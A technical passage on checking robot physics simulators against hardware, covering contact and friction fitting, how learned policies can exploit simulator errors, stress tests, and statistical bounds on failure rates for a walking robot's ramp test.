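The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot about the size of a person. Acosta and colleagues started each simulation just before landing and replayed the torques measured at the motors. They left out Bullet because it could not model the reflected inertia of Cassie's motors. They also considered NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, but at the time users could not adjust the softness of its contacts, and its accuracy on their data was poor.

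Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the downward speed of Cassie's pelvis well, including how quickly it changed during the impact. A wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well. MuJoCo had the lower overall error this time, although its model of Cassie included linkages that the Drake model approximated. Both did worse when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated robot twisted too much. The researchers suggest that Cassie's real feet resist twisting because they touch the ground over an area, an effect the simulated point contacts could not reproduce.

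They conclude that simulators can be an appropriate tool for designing and verifying controllers in tasks with many impacts, and that the contact parameters don't need extensive fitting. The evidence supports the second conclusion for stiffness and damping but not for friction, because the errors for the cube depended strongly on the friction coefficient. The errors for Cassie did not, but only because its feet never slipped, so those jumps cannot show whether the simulated friction was right.

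The researchers also compared only the 50 milliseconds around each landing, so that errors in Cassie's simulated springs and joints would not outweigh errors in the simulated contact. A short window makes sense for studying impacts, but a robot of Cassie's size takes several tenths of a second to fall. The result therefore supports a claim that the simulated robot lands at the right speed, but it doesn't show that the real robot stays upright.

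All three simulators did badly on several of the cube tosses. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly separated these tosses from the rest, though many involved an edge or corner hitting the table with friction. A foot that catches the top edge of the ramp makes a similar contact.

### Fitted friction belongs to one simulator

A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, which none of the fitted values matches. According to Acosta and colleagues, each simulator may need its own value to make up for effects that its contact model leaves out. An engineer who used Bullet's fitted value of 0.36 in Drake would give the simulated cube more than three times the friction coefficient that fit best there.

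A friction coefficient fitted to impacts may be wrong for an object at rest, even within the same simulator. By Coulomb's law, a cube with a coefficient of 0.18 slides on a ramp steeper than 10.2 degrees. With Bullet's fitted coefficient it would hold up to 19.8 degrees, and with Drake's only up to 5.7. An engineer who fits Bullet to tosses and then uses the same coefficient in a ramp test could approve a slope almost twice as steep as the real cube can rest on.

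Yin and colleagues took parameters fitted in one physics engine and used them in others. For a kettle and a sponge, the fitted values still brought the simulation closer to the recordings than the original values did. For a box of chewing gum, they made the match worse in both PhysX and the GPU version of MuJoCo.

A fitted friction coefficient can be physically unrealistic and still reproduce some of a robot's measured behavior. *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026) had to lower the coefficient in MuJoCo to 0.008, below that of most ice, before a robot on rigid ground matched the walking speed measured on sand. The average speed was then within 5%, but the height of the body was wrong because the simulated robot did not sink in. A measured coefficient may not be enough either. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a small four-legged robot, measured a coefficient of 0.6 and used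 it in MuJoCo, but also had to change the contact softness to stop rapid leg movements from making the robot slide.

A test report should give both the measured and the fitted friction coefficients, and name the engine, version, time step and contact type used for the fit. If the two coefficients differ greatly, the engineer should run the safety test with each and use the worse result.

### What hardware comparisons exist for ODE

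Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, tracked a small robot arm through three movements with cameras accurate to a millimetre. They then simulated the movements in seven combinations of simulator and physics engine, mostly with default settings. ODE, run inside the V-Rep simulator, became unstable, apparently because parts of the arm model touched each other. Its accumulated position error exceeded 10¹⁷ metres, and tuning did not help.

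Several other engines followed the freely moving arm closely but failed when it pushed a cube. The real cube moved 9.8 centimetres and stayed upright. MuJoCo moved it 11.4 centimetres and one version of Bullet moved it 8.7, but the cube tipped through 90 degrees in both. The engines that kept it upright moved it less than 1.4 centimetres. Whether MuJoCo passes therefore depends on whether the safety property concerns distance or tipping.

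ODE did better in *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (Collins, McVicar and colleagues, 2019), which covers ten tasks with 20 recordings of each. Of six combinations of simulator and physics engine, V-Rep with ODE came closest to the objects' real resting positions, but its average position error was still about 34 times the spread of the real results. Simulated cones rolled for about 68 seconds, while real ones rolled for 56 to 58. In the two tasks with a cylinder, the arm in V-Rep never touched the cylinder under any engine, probably because the simulated motors responded differently from the real ones.

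With every V-Rep engine, the simulated force sensor at the wrist was wrong by tens of millions of newtons because the joint that held it was numerically unstable. The researchers suggest that smaller time steps could fix this. They left friction and most other settings at their defaults and say that they did not intend to rank the simulators. Their results show how the simulators perform without tuning, so they can't be used to judge how accurate a carefully fitted ODE model could be.

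Most of the other comparisons involve robots that drive. *Dynamic Modeling and Simulation of a Four-wheel Skid-Steer Mobile Robot* (2021) compares Gazebo, which normally ran on ODE at the time, with a real Husky, a robot that turns by skidding its wheels. The simulated Husky skidded too much, and its path differed significantly from the real one. *How to pick a mobile robot simulator* (2022) reports better results for Gazebo with the same robot on mixed terrain, not far behind CoppeliaSim, V-Rep's successor. The comparison closest to the ramp test is in *Survey and comparative study of free simulation software for mobile robots* (2016), by Torres-Torriti, Arredondo and Castillo-Pizarro. They compared ODE, Gazebo and two other simulators on a road with varying slope and checked the results against a real robot.

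*Reinforcement Learning-Based Model Matching to Reduce the Sim-Real Gap in COBRA* (2024) compares a snake-like robot with its simulation in Webots with the ODE physics engine. When both made the same joint motions, their heads ended up in different places.

*Skid-steer friction calibration protocol for digital twin creation* describes how to calibrate friction settings for Gazebo with ODE using a real robot's motion sensor and wheel measurements. *OpenScout v1.1 mobile robot* (2025) reports that its team planned to use this protocol, which they believed could achieve millimetre precision on a suitable floor. But the version of Gazebo they had chosen no longer supported ODE, so they matched only the robot's approximate driving and turning speeds.

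There appears to be no published work comparing ODE with hardware for a legged robot's landings, slips or falls, or showing that ODE's contact forces are accurate enough for a force limit. Gazebo's developers superimposed simulated walking runs from different engines and reported at ROSCon (2014) that the trajectories looked similar, but that it was "hard to say more without validation". The cube results for Bullet are mildly encouraging because its solver, like ODE's QuickStep, handles contacts one at a time and can stop early. But those results don't cover ODE's friction rules or Cassie's joints, so anyone relying on an ODE test of a walking robot has to compare the simulation with that robot.

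### Hardware comparisons for current engines

The evidence for newer engines is better, but each study covers a narrow task. Hong and colleagues used a simulator based on NVIDIA's Isaac tools for their force-plate experiment. Their walking test consisted of five laps with each leg model. The gap in speed and turning rate averaged 17.3% of the commanded values with the plain leg model and 9.9% with the most complete one. Varying the leg parameters widely during training increased the gap to 21.5%.

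*Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) compares contact forces in MuJoCo with those measured on hardware. In both, a robot finger tapped a surface three times with the same commands, controller gains and effort limit. The two force curves had different shapes, and their root-mean-square difference was 5.3 N. The researchers chose to train their force estimators on measurements from the real robot. The comparison shows that matching the commands does not guarantee matching forces, but it covered only one finger and one sequence of taps, so it does not show how large the error would be in other cases.

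Researchers can use a manikin to study contact with people. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), a robot arm pressed on the forearm and abdomen of a soft medical manikin, and the researchers fitted the simulation to the measured relation between force and depth. They note that the fit covers pressing but not release, that they did not calibrate the upper arm separately, and that real flesh may be softer or stiffer than the manikin. A test based on this model could support a claim about slow pressing on the manikin's forearm and abdomen, but extending the claim to a patient would require further measurements.

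*Ostrich* suggests that choosing a better engine may not be enough. After fitting, the three engines it compared, including MuJoCo, had similar errors, concentrated in drives with many turns. On four of the real drives, the robot achieved between 11% and 30% of its ideal turning rate, depending partly on its speed. A constant friction coefficient can reproduce only one of these values. All three engines used a constant coefficient, so agreement between them would not have revealed the problem.

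### Why average error can mislead

In the cube tests, Drake's average rotation error was 16.5 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. When the standard deviation is larger than the average, most errors are usually small and a few are very large. For example, if nine tosses in ten were off by 10 degrees and the tenth by 75, the average and standard deviation would be almost the same as Drake's. Acosta and colleagues traced the large errors to cubes that came to rest on the wrong face. For a safety property such as "lands on the correct face", those few tosses would matter far more than the average error.

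The same is probably true of a walking robot. Contact models are least reliable when a foot slips or strikes an edge, and an error of one degree can determine whether the robot recovers from a near-fall.

Ordinary recordings contain few of these events. If a foot slips in 2% of crossings, 50 recorded crossings contain one slip on average, and there is a 36% chance that they contain none. The engineer would need about 1,500 crossings to collect 30 slips. A fit to only 50 crossings would mostly reflect normal walking and, as with Cassie, could leave the friction coefficient almost undetermined.

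The engineer should report the simulator's errors for slips, edge contacts and near-falls separately from those for normal walking, and should also check whether the simulator and the robot agree on which runs end in a fall. Suppose the real robot falls in 10 of 40 provoked stumbles, and the simulated robot stays up in 3 of those 10. The simulator has missed 30% of the falls, even if its average error in tilt is small. The engineer should count falls that occur only in the simulator separately, because they make the test too strict rather than unsafe. When a run is close to the boundary between falling and staying up, the engineer can repeat the simulation with starting states that vary within the accuracy of the sensors. If the real robot fell but the simulated robot stays up in every repeat, measurement error in the starting state is an unlikely explanation, and the model is probably wrong.

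### Recording slips and near-falls safely

Much of the missing data can come from testing parts of the robot separately. In *Automated Acquisition of Anisotropic Friction* (2019), a robot arm tilts a platform until the object on it slides, while a tracking system records the motion. Nothing pushes or holds the object, and the arm can repeat the test in many directions. An engineer could put a spare foot on a sample of the ramp's surface, load the foot with the weight it normally carries, and run the test with the surface dry, wet and dusty. Dropping the foot onto the sample at different angles would add data on edge impacts, which the simulators had trouble reproducing for the cube.

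Force tests can start at low impact speeds. For a springy surface, the peak force is proportional to the impact speed, so testers can check at 0.1 and 0.2 metres per second whether the simulated stiffness is about right before trying 0.5. For a legged robot, the setup used by Hong and colleagues is fairly safe because the feet stay planted while the body moves. A force plate records the changing load.

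The engineer has to test slips and stumbles on the whole robot. A slippery plate under one foot can make the robot slip on a level, padded floor, where a fall is less dangerous than one from the ramp. A slack harness can catch the robot, but its pull changes the motion, so the engineer should either discard the data recorded after it tightens or measure the pull and apply it in the simulator. The trials should become harder in small steps, with a tilt limit at which the harness takes over. Stumbles from which the robot recovers are also useful, because they show how close it can come to falling and still recover.

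The simulator can help engineers choose which trials to run on hardware. If they vary the slope, friction and walking speed, most settings will produce falls in either almost all simulated runs or almost none. Hardware trials are most useful at settings where about half the simulated runs end in a fall, because small modelling errors change the outcome most often there. Some trials should also use settings where the simulated robot almost never falls, because if the real robot fell there, it would reveal the most dangerous kind of error.

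## When a policy exploits the simulator, and how to test for it

Recordings show a simulator's error only in the motions that someone chose to record. A learned policy can produce other motions, because training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

### Why training finds the simulator's errors

For any policy,

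simulated score = hardware score + the simulator's error for that policy

Training selects for the highest simulated score. A policy can score highly because it controls the robot well or because a large simulator error works in its favour, and training rewards both equally.

Choosing the policy that does best in simulation tends to make its failure rate look too low, even if the simulator's errors average zero across all candidates. Suppose 100 policies would each fail in 5% of runs on hardware, and the simulator's error in failure rate varies between policies, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best policy in simulation will then show a failure rate of about 2.5% on average, or about 1.8% if there are 1,000 candidates.

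Testing the winner in the same simulator doesn't reveal this. Ten thousand new runs would give 2.5% again, with a narrow confidence interval, because the error comes from how this policy interacts with the simulator, not from chance differences between runs.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for domain randomisation, which means training while the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, vary at random. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average score of policy θ over n random sets of parameters, and J(θ) its average over all possible sets. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

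E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

The best score found on a sample of simulator parameters is, on average, at least as high as the best score any policy can achieve across the full distribution. This bias shrinks as the sample grows, and a test with newly drawn parameters can expose it. But this reasoning covers the real robot only if the robot is like one more draw from the same distribution. If every draw contains the same error, such as approximating the friction cone with a pyramid, testing on new draws won't reveal it.

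### Exploits that depend on contact

The problem appeared early in evolutionary robotics, which develops controllers by repeated selection and mutation. Early work recommended very simple simulations with random noise in the sensors and motors, so that a controller could not depend on small details. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena, so they selected controllers for transferability as well as performance. The review also credits them with the term "reality gap", but the term seems older, because Muratore and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had used it for two decades.

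*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes two well-known examples. Simulated creatures evolved for locomotion became tall and fell or somersaulted instead of walking, and players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek "surfed" on top of obstacles. Only the surfing exploited the physics engine. A tall body would also fall over in reality, so the first example shows a gap in the objective, as does the robot that skids down the ramp upright.

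A wheeled robot crossing a room in the Habitat simulator slid along any wall it hit, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Trained policies used the sliding to cut corners, and the simulator scored some of these moves as straight lines through the wall.

*IndustReal* (2023) notes that some overlap between solid parts is unavoidable in fast simulators, and that an assembly policy can exploit the resulting errors to raise its score. When training a robot to insert pegs, the researchers ignored the score from any episode with more than 1 millimetre of overlap and, below that limit, gave less weight to episodes with deeper overlap. This combination worked best both for avoiding overlap and for learning the task.

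A humanoid may benefit when the simulator ignores contact between its own limbs. *∇Mimic* (2026) retested policies that another method had trained to copy human movements without simulating these contacts. Their score fell from 0.87 to 0.75 when the researchers switched the contacts on.

Rapidly changing motor commands are another warning sign. *Learning Variable Impedance Control for Contact Sensitive Tasks* (2019) describes policies that performed very well in simulation by changing their commands quickly. On a real robot, such changes can cause oscillations and possibly destabilise it. The researchers added a reward for motions that the real robot could follow.

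A policy can use contact in surprising ways without exploiting the simulator. In *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* (2019), a simulated humanoid learned to let its feet alternately stick and slip during fast turns. People also pivot on a sliding foot. Whether a real robot could do the same depends on how accurately the simulator models the change between sticking and slipping, which simulation alone cannot show.

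Simulator errors can also make a policy look worse than it is. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied runs in which a policy placed an object correctly in a container and a simulator error then sent it flying out. In one run, a can left its basket at 22 metres per second. The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which made the engine report overlaps of about 2 centimetres between shapes that were typically 1.5 centimetres apart. With a smaller threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before. Such errors usually make a test too strict, but they also occurred in 19 successful runs, and a can that flew out sometimes landed back in the basket.

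### Whether simulated scores predict hardware scores

If exploitation is common, a policy that does well in simulation should often do poorly on hardware. Researchers test this by scoring several policies in both settings and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Kadian and colleagues ran nine navigation policies in three room layouts, 405 times on a real robot and 405 times in a scanned copy of the room. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for a score that also rewards short paths. With sliding allowed, almost every policy succeeded nearly every time in simulation, although their success rates on the robot differed widely. A safety test that every candidate passes likewise can't distinguish between them.

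Switching off the sliding raised the correlations to 0.844 and 0.875. Of the 36 policy pairs, the number that changed order between simulation and reality fell from 9 to 5. As a check, the path correlations calculated from each policy's published scores are 0.61 and 0.87 after rounding. However, the researchers chose the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine policies and did not test those settings on new policies, so the improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

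Matching the real set-up also made a large difference in *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023). Across four manipulation tasks, hardware scores had a correlation of −0.475 with scores on a general benchmark and 0.895 with scores in simulations built to resemble the real experiments.

Recent results for manipulation range from excellent to poor. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, using real results from 752 tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

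*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results, which considers only the order of the policies, was 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70 for three simulated benchmarks. In tests with altered lighting and image quality, one benchmark had a rank correlation of zero and ranked the policy that performed best in the real runs fourth. These policies rely on camera images, so the errors may come more from the simulated images than from simulated contact. Briefly retraining the policies on data from the best simulator raised that simulator's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875.

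There is less evidence for walking robots, and it is less encouraging. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested 13 policies that made a Unitree G1 humanoid step in place. The rank correlation between results in MuJoCo and on the real robot stayed below 0.25. All the policies were snapshots from late in training, when the score had levelled off, and similar policies are harder to rank than very different ones. But engineers face this situation when they choose which version of a policy to deploy.

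Khor and Weng then tested five policies on uneven, soft and slippery ground. In the simulator, they replaced the difficult ground with random pushes on the feet and ankles. The rank correlation between simulated and real scores was 1.0 for general performance but −0.3 for a score based only on how upright and steady the torso stayed. With five policies, −0.3 is hard to distinguish from no relationship. Even so, the simulated scores did not predict real steadiness, which is the closest measure of whether a robot stays up.

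In *LocoManiLab* (2026), three policies for a humanoid that walks and handles objects ranked in the same overall order in simulation and on hardware, although two of them swapped places on one task. Each policy had only 10 hardware trials per task, and three policies would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rates

Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that simulated failure rates are right. Consider three policies for the ramp:

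| Policy | Simulated failure rate | Hardware failure rate | Hardware ÷ simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% | 20 |
| B | 0.2% | 5% | 25 |
| C | 0.3% | 9% | 30 |

The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, and the ordinary correlation is 0.997. An engineer choosing one would rightly choose A. But if the safety requirement is a failure rate below 1%, all three policies pass in simulation and fail on hardware. Correlation doesn't detect this problem because it stays the same when every simulated rate is multiplied by the same number.

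In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on a robot arm under four sets of conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each policy and set. They recorded whether the robot completed its task and whether it broke a safety rule. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations.

The largest difference came in a cluttered scene after the researchers moved the objects or changed the appearance of the target. The simulator ranked the policies correctly by how often they completed the task safely, but it showed no violations in 30 runs of each policy, whereas the real robot had 17, 20 and 16. Over the whole comparison, violations occurred in 46 of 360 simulated runs and 123 of 360 real ones.

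Peng and colleagues caution that the simulated and real scenes matched only approximately, and that a person judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from the scenes or the scoring. But most engineers would face the same problems, which were not apparent from the high correlation for task success. To correct a simulated failure rate, an engineer needs hardware trials paired with simulated runs, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

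### A stress test for the policy

A stress test changes the simulator while keeping the policy fixed. If the policy depends on a particular simulator error, its results should change when that error changes. The table lists the changes to try.

| Change to the simulation | What it can expose | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Draw friction, damping, delay and mass from measured ranges | Dependence on one exact value | The policy may fail on a robot or surface within the measured range |
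| Search those ranges for failures | Rare combinations that random draws miss | The combination needs a hardware trial |
| Halve the time step and tighten the solver | Dependence on numerical error | The original result was not reliable |
| Rotate the friction axes | Dependence on the friction pyramid's extra grip | The simulator is wrong, because real friction has no such axes |
| Use a simulator with a different contact model | Dependence on one engine's contact rules | At least one simulator is wrong, and hardware must decide |

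The friction and damping ranges for the ramp test come from the tilt tests and joint recordings described earlier, and the delay range comes from timing logs. The mass range runs from no load to the heaviest permitted load. Reusing the training ranges would only test the policy under conditions it was trained on. Very wide ranges would include robots that could not exist and produce failures that nobody needs to fix.

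Adding randomness doesn't necessarily make a simulator more realistic. Kadian and colleagues added random motor errors modeled on measurements of the same type of robot, but their simulator predicted the hardware results best with no motor errors.

Random sampling estimates how often the policy fails across the parameter ranges, but it can miss a small dangerous region. Suppose the robot falls only when friction is in the lowest 5% of its range and damping, delay and mass are all in the highest 5% of theirs. If each parameter is drawn independently and uniformly, this happens on average once in 160,000 runs, so 10,000 runs have only about a 6% chance of including it. Testing all 16 combinations of the highest and lowest values would find the failure.

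Failures can also lie between the extremes. To find them, the search needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest margin between the robot's tilt and the angle at which it would topple. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a smooth statistical model to the results so far, then tries settings where the model predicts a small margin or its prediction is very uncertain.

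*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) applies this method to a four-legged Unitree A1. The robot had to reach a commanded speed without overshooting too far and then stay close to it. A positive margin meant it passed. The search varied the commanded speed, and the worst margin it found in the simulator was 0.014. The real robot's worst run in the laboratory had a margin of −0.045. The researchers think the battery's voltage had dropped, which left the motors too weak to hold the highest speed.

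They had also searched for the largest difference between the simulated and real margins. It was 0.105 in the laboratory, which gives a cautious estimate of

0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091

for the worst case on hardware. The estimate correctly warned that the real robot might fail. The difference was largest, at 0.127, when the robot walked backwards on a ramp of about 4 degrees. All the failures outside the laboratory involved slipping.

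The engineer can't calculate a failure rate by counting the failures a search finds, because the search targets bad conditions. Such a search may not be a good way to compare policies either. Khor and Weng trained a separate program to push on the robot's joints and links to disturb each policy as much as possible. The resulting ranking predicted the hardware ranking no better than the ordinary simulation did.

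**Changing the numerical settings.** When the engineer halves the time step, the policy should still issue commands at its usual rate, or the test will change the controller as well as the physics. In ODE, the engineer also needs to adjust ERP and CFM to keep the contact stiffness the same. Each run should start from the same conditions as a run with the original settings, so that the engineer can compare the results in pairs.

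A few pairs will differ by chance, because a tiny change can decide whether a stumbling robot falls. Suppose that, out of 10,000 runs, 40 change from pass to fail and 38 from fail to pass. The failure rate has barely changed, although those 78 runs are worth inspecting. If 60 change from pass to fail and only 5 from fail to pass, the failure rate has risen by 0.55 percentage points, and the original settings probably made the policy look more reliable than it is. The engineer should then keep halving the step until the rate settles.

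Tightening the solver may make no difference. *∇Mimic* found that using 100 solver iterations instead of 10 had no measurable effect on the policies' scores. Tightening the solver may also make an existing error worse. When Zhou and colleagues increased the number of PhysX iterations in a test with the can and basket, the typical speed at which the can flew out rose from 8.8 to 16.8 metres per second, probably because a more accurate solver removes a false overlap more completely. An unchanged result therefore rules out only the errors that the solver setting affects.

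**Rotating the friction axes.** A policy can learn to push in the directions where the friction pyramid gives too much grip. To test for this, the engineer should rotate the ramp and the robot together in 15-degree steps, or rotate the friction axes if the engine allows it. The failure rate should be the same at every angle, apart from random variation. If it is 0.2% at one angle and 6% at another, the engineer should switch to the full friction cone and repeat the test.

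**Changing the simulator.** Many teams already test in a second simulator. *HuMBLE* (2026), for example, trained policies for Boston Dynamics' Atlas and the Unitree G1 in Isaac Lab and repeated the robustness tests in MuJoCo. Such a test needs difficult conditions to be informative. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a policy trained in Isaac Lab got the robot up in every MuJoCo run without pushes. With pushes above 100 newtons, it recovered in fewer than a quarter of the runs that began with the robot sitting or lying on its back.

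If the two simulators disagree, the engineer should first check that they describe the same robot. In *∇Mimic*, switching on contact between the robot's own limbs was enough to reproduce the drop in score within one engine, though the drop could have been mistaken for a difference between two engines. Friction values also need checking, because a value fitted in one engine may be wrong in another.

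Contact softness can matter as much as the choice of engine. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket in 300 slightly different positions. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them and MuJoCo in 5%, but stiffer contacts raised MuJoCo's figure to 42%. An engineer who compared only the default settings might have thought MuJoCo was largely free of the problem.

To find the cause of a disagreement, the engineer can replay a run and change one setting. Zhou and colleagues' tool records every motor command, repeats the run exactly, and then repeats it with the change switched on shortly before the suspicious contact. If the outcome changes, that setting caused the difference. Replay works less well over longer periods because it repeats the same commands, while the real policy would have reacted to the new situation. Leaving a change on throughout a new run can also be misleading. When the researchers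 limited how fast PhysX could separate overlapping objects, one policy's success on another basket task fell from 87.5% to 50%, so the limit may have interfered with contacts the task needed.

When the simulators still disagree after these checks, the engineer should use the worse result until someone has tested the disputed conditions on hardware, rather than average the results or choose the more popular engine.

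### Effects that no setting includes

Varying a parameter can't reproduce an effect that the simulator doesn't model. Akella and colleagues' search covered every speed in the stated range, but it could not have found a failure caused by a weakening battery unless the simulator modeled the battery.

In *PGDG* (2026), a pair of robot arms handled cardboard boxes in four tasks, with 40 real trials of each. Most failures happened because the box slipped unexpectedly. The researchers attribute this mainly to the cardboard, which gave way under pressure and became rounded at the edges, while the simulated box stayed rigid. The real box therefore had less effective friction, and the contact forces pointed in slightly different directions. Lowering the simulated friction could imitate the loss of friction but not the change in force directions. Testing in another rigid-body engine would not have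 helped, because it would also have kept the box rigid.

In this case the simulator still predicted, for all four tasks, which of two training methods would work better. An effect the simulator omits can cause most of the failures on hardware without changing how the methods rank.

One precaution is to check that the policy stays within the conditions under which the simulator was validated. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), which concerns a robotic fish, suggests that a simple simulator is reliable only for motions like those used to fit it, and that an unrestricted policy has "every incentive" to go beyond them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not prove this, since they never ran an unrestricted policy on the physical robot. To keep the policy within the simulator's reliable range, they let it control only a few features of the swimming motion.

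For the ramp test, the engineer can compare the simulated crossings with the hardware recordings used for validation. The comparison should cover the highest joint speeds, how quickly the motor commands change, and how fast the feet slide. If the policy often goes outside the recorded range, the engineer should record those motions on the robot or limit the policy's commands.

### The reply from successful transfer

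Many policies trained only in simulation work on real robots, so they probably don't depend heavily on simulator errors. Domain randomisation may explain why, because a trick that works only at one friction coefficient or one delay fails in most training runs, and the policy is unlikely to learn it. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) credits successful transfer mainly to domain randomisation and fitted actuator models, although randomisation also makes policies less well suited to any particular robot.

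In *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018) trained policies in simulation for three small robots that worked together to push an object. The policies worked on the real robots without more training, and those trained on several versions of the model tolerated errors better. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports transfer to seven different humanoids without retraining. All seven followed the commanded speed less accurately than in simulation, and the researchers attribute the larger differences to gears, play in the joints and other hardware details.

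These results are good evidence that exploitation doesn't usually ruin ordinary walking or pushing, but much weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. In *HuGo* (2026), the best policies for two humanoid tasks succeeded in 14 of 15 and 10 of 15 hardware trials, close to their success rates in simulation. Even with 14 successes in 15 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence.

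A successful run may also be unsafe. In Peng and colleagues' simulated tests, the robot broke a safety rule before finishing the task in 6% to 21% of successful runs, depending on the retrained policy.

Policies in published demonstrations have often been through another round of selection. Khor and Weng describe a common practice in which engineers try several high-scoring policies on the robot and keep one that works. This is a sensible way to find a good policy, and it removes many that depend on the simulator's errors. But it would probably miss an exploit that causes a fall once in 200 crossings, since a policy with that fault has a 90% chance of completing 20 trial crossings without a fall.

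## Turning simulated runs and hardware trials into a bound

Twenty crossings without a fall cannot rule out a fault that causes one fall in 200 crossings. We can use elementary probability to calculate how many crossings would be enough, and how many of those hardware trials simulated runs can replace.

### Hardware trials alone

Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. It then completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean series, the engineer can reject every value of p that would have given this result less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

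upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A bound of 5% requires 59 trials without a failure, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. At two minutes per crossing, 2,995 crossings of the ramp take about 100 hours.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the corresponding rule for a series of trials that includes failures. The bound is the highest failure rate that would still give the robot a 5% chance of failing as few times as it did. Establishing a bound of one in a thousand takes about 4,740 trials if the robot falls once and about 6,290 if it falls twice. The engineer must choose the number of trials beforehand, because extending the series after a fall would give an unsafe policy extra chances to pass.

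The test also rejects many policies that meet the requirement. A policy that falls once in 2,000 crossings, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 2,995 without a fall. For a 90% chance, the failure rate would have to be about one in 28,000.

For a force limit, the engineer can use the measured forces as well as the pass/fail results. Another of Vincent and colleagues' rules gives 95% confidence that at least 99% of future peak forces will be no higher than the highest of 299 measured peaks. If that highest peak is 90 N and the limit is 140 N, the engineer also knows that this bound is 50 N below the limit.

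### What simulated runs can bound

Vincent and colleagues wrote these rules mainly for simulated runs, which cost almost nothing. Even a million runs without a failure bound only the simulated failure rate. That bound applies to the robot only if the simulator exactly reproduces the robot's motion, including its randomness. The researchers state this assumption and concede that it never holds exactly.

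They also derive bounds that tolerate a stated amount of difference between simulation and reality, but someone has to supply that amount. To bound the failure rate at one in a thousand, the engineer would need to know that the hardware failure rate exceeds the simulated one by less than 0.1 percentage points, which only hardware trials can show.

### Correcting the simulator with matched trials

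A more economical approach measures the difference on a small number of matched trials. For each one, the engineer draws a slope, surface, starting position and load, runs the real robot under those conditions, and simulates the same crossing. A failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0. The estimate is then

hardware failure rate ≈ simulated failure rate over many runs + average of (hardware score − simulated score) over the matched trials

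If the real robot fails six times in 100 matched trials and the simulated robot fails twice, the average difference is 4 percentage points. If a further 100,000 simulated runs have a failure rate of 2%, the estimated hardware failure rate is 6%, the same as from the hardware trials alone. If they have a failure rate of 3%, the 100 matched conditions were probably a little easier than average, and the estimate rises to 7%.

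The correction removes the simulator's average error, however large it is. Its effect on precision depends on whether the simulated failures occur in the same pairs as the hardware failures. With hardware alone, the variance per trial is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. If both simulated failures match hardware failures, the difference is 1 in four pairs and 0 in the other 96, so the variance falls to 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and the engineer needs about a third fewer trials for the same precision. If neither matches, the difference is 1 in six pairs and −1 in two, so the variance rises to 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, and the engineer needs 39% more trials than with hardware alone.

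The remedy is to multiply the simulated scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. The best weight is the covariance of the hardware and simulated scores divided by the variance of the simulated scores.

| Simulated failures that match hardware failures | Variance at full weight | Best weight | Variance at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.0384 | 0.96 | 0.0384 |
| One | 0.0584 | 0.45 | 0.0524 |
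| Neither | 0.0784 | about 0 | 0.0564 |

Even with one match out of two, the full correction is slightly worse than ignoring the simulator, while the weighted correction needs about 7% fewer trials.

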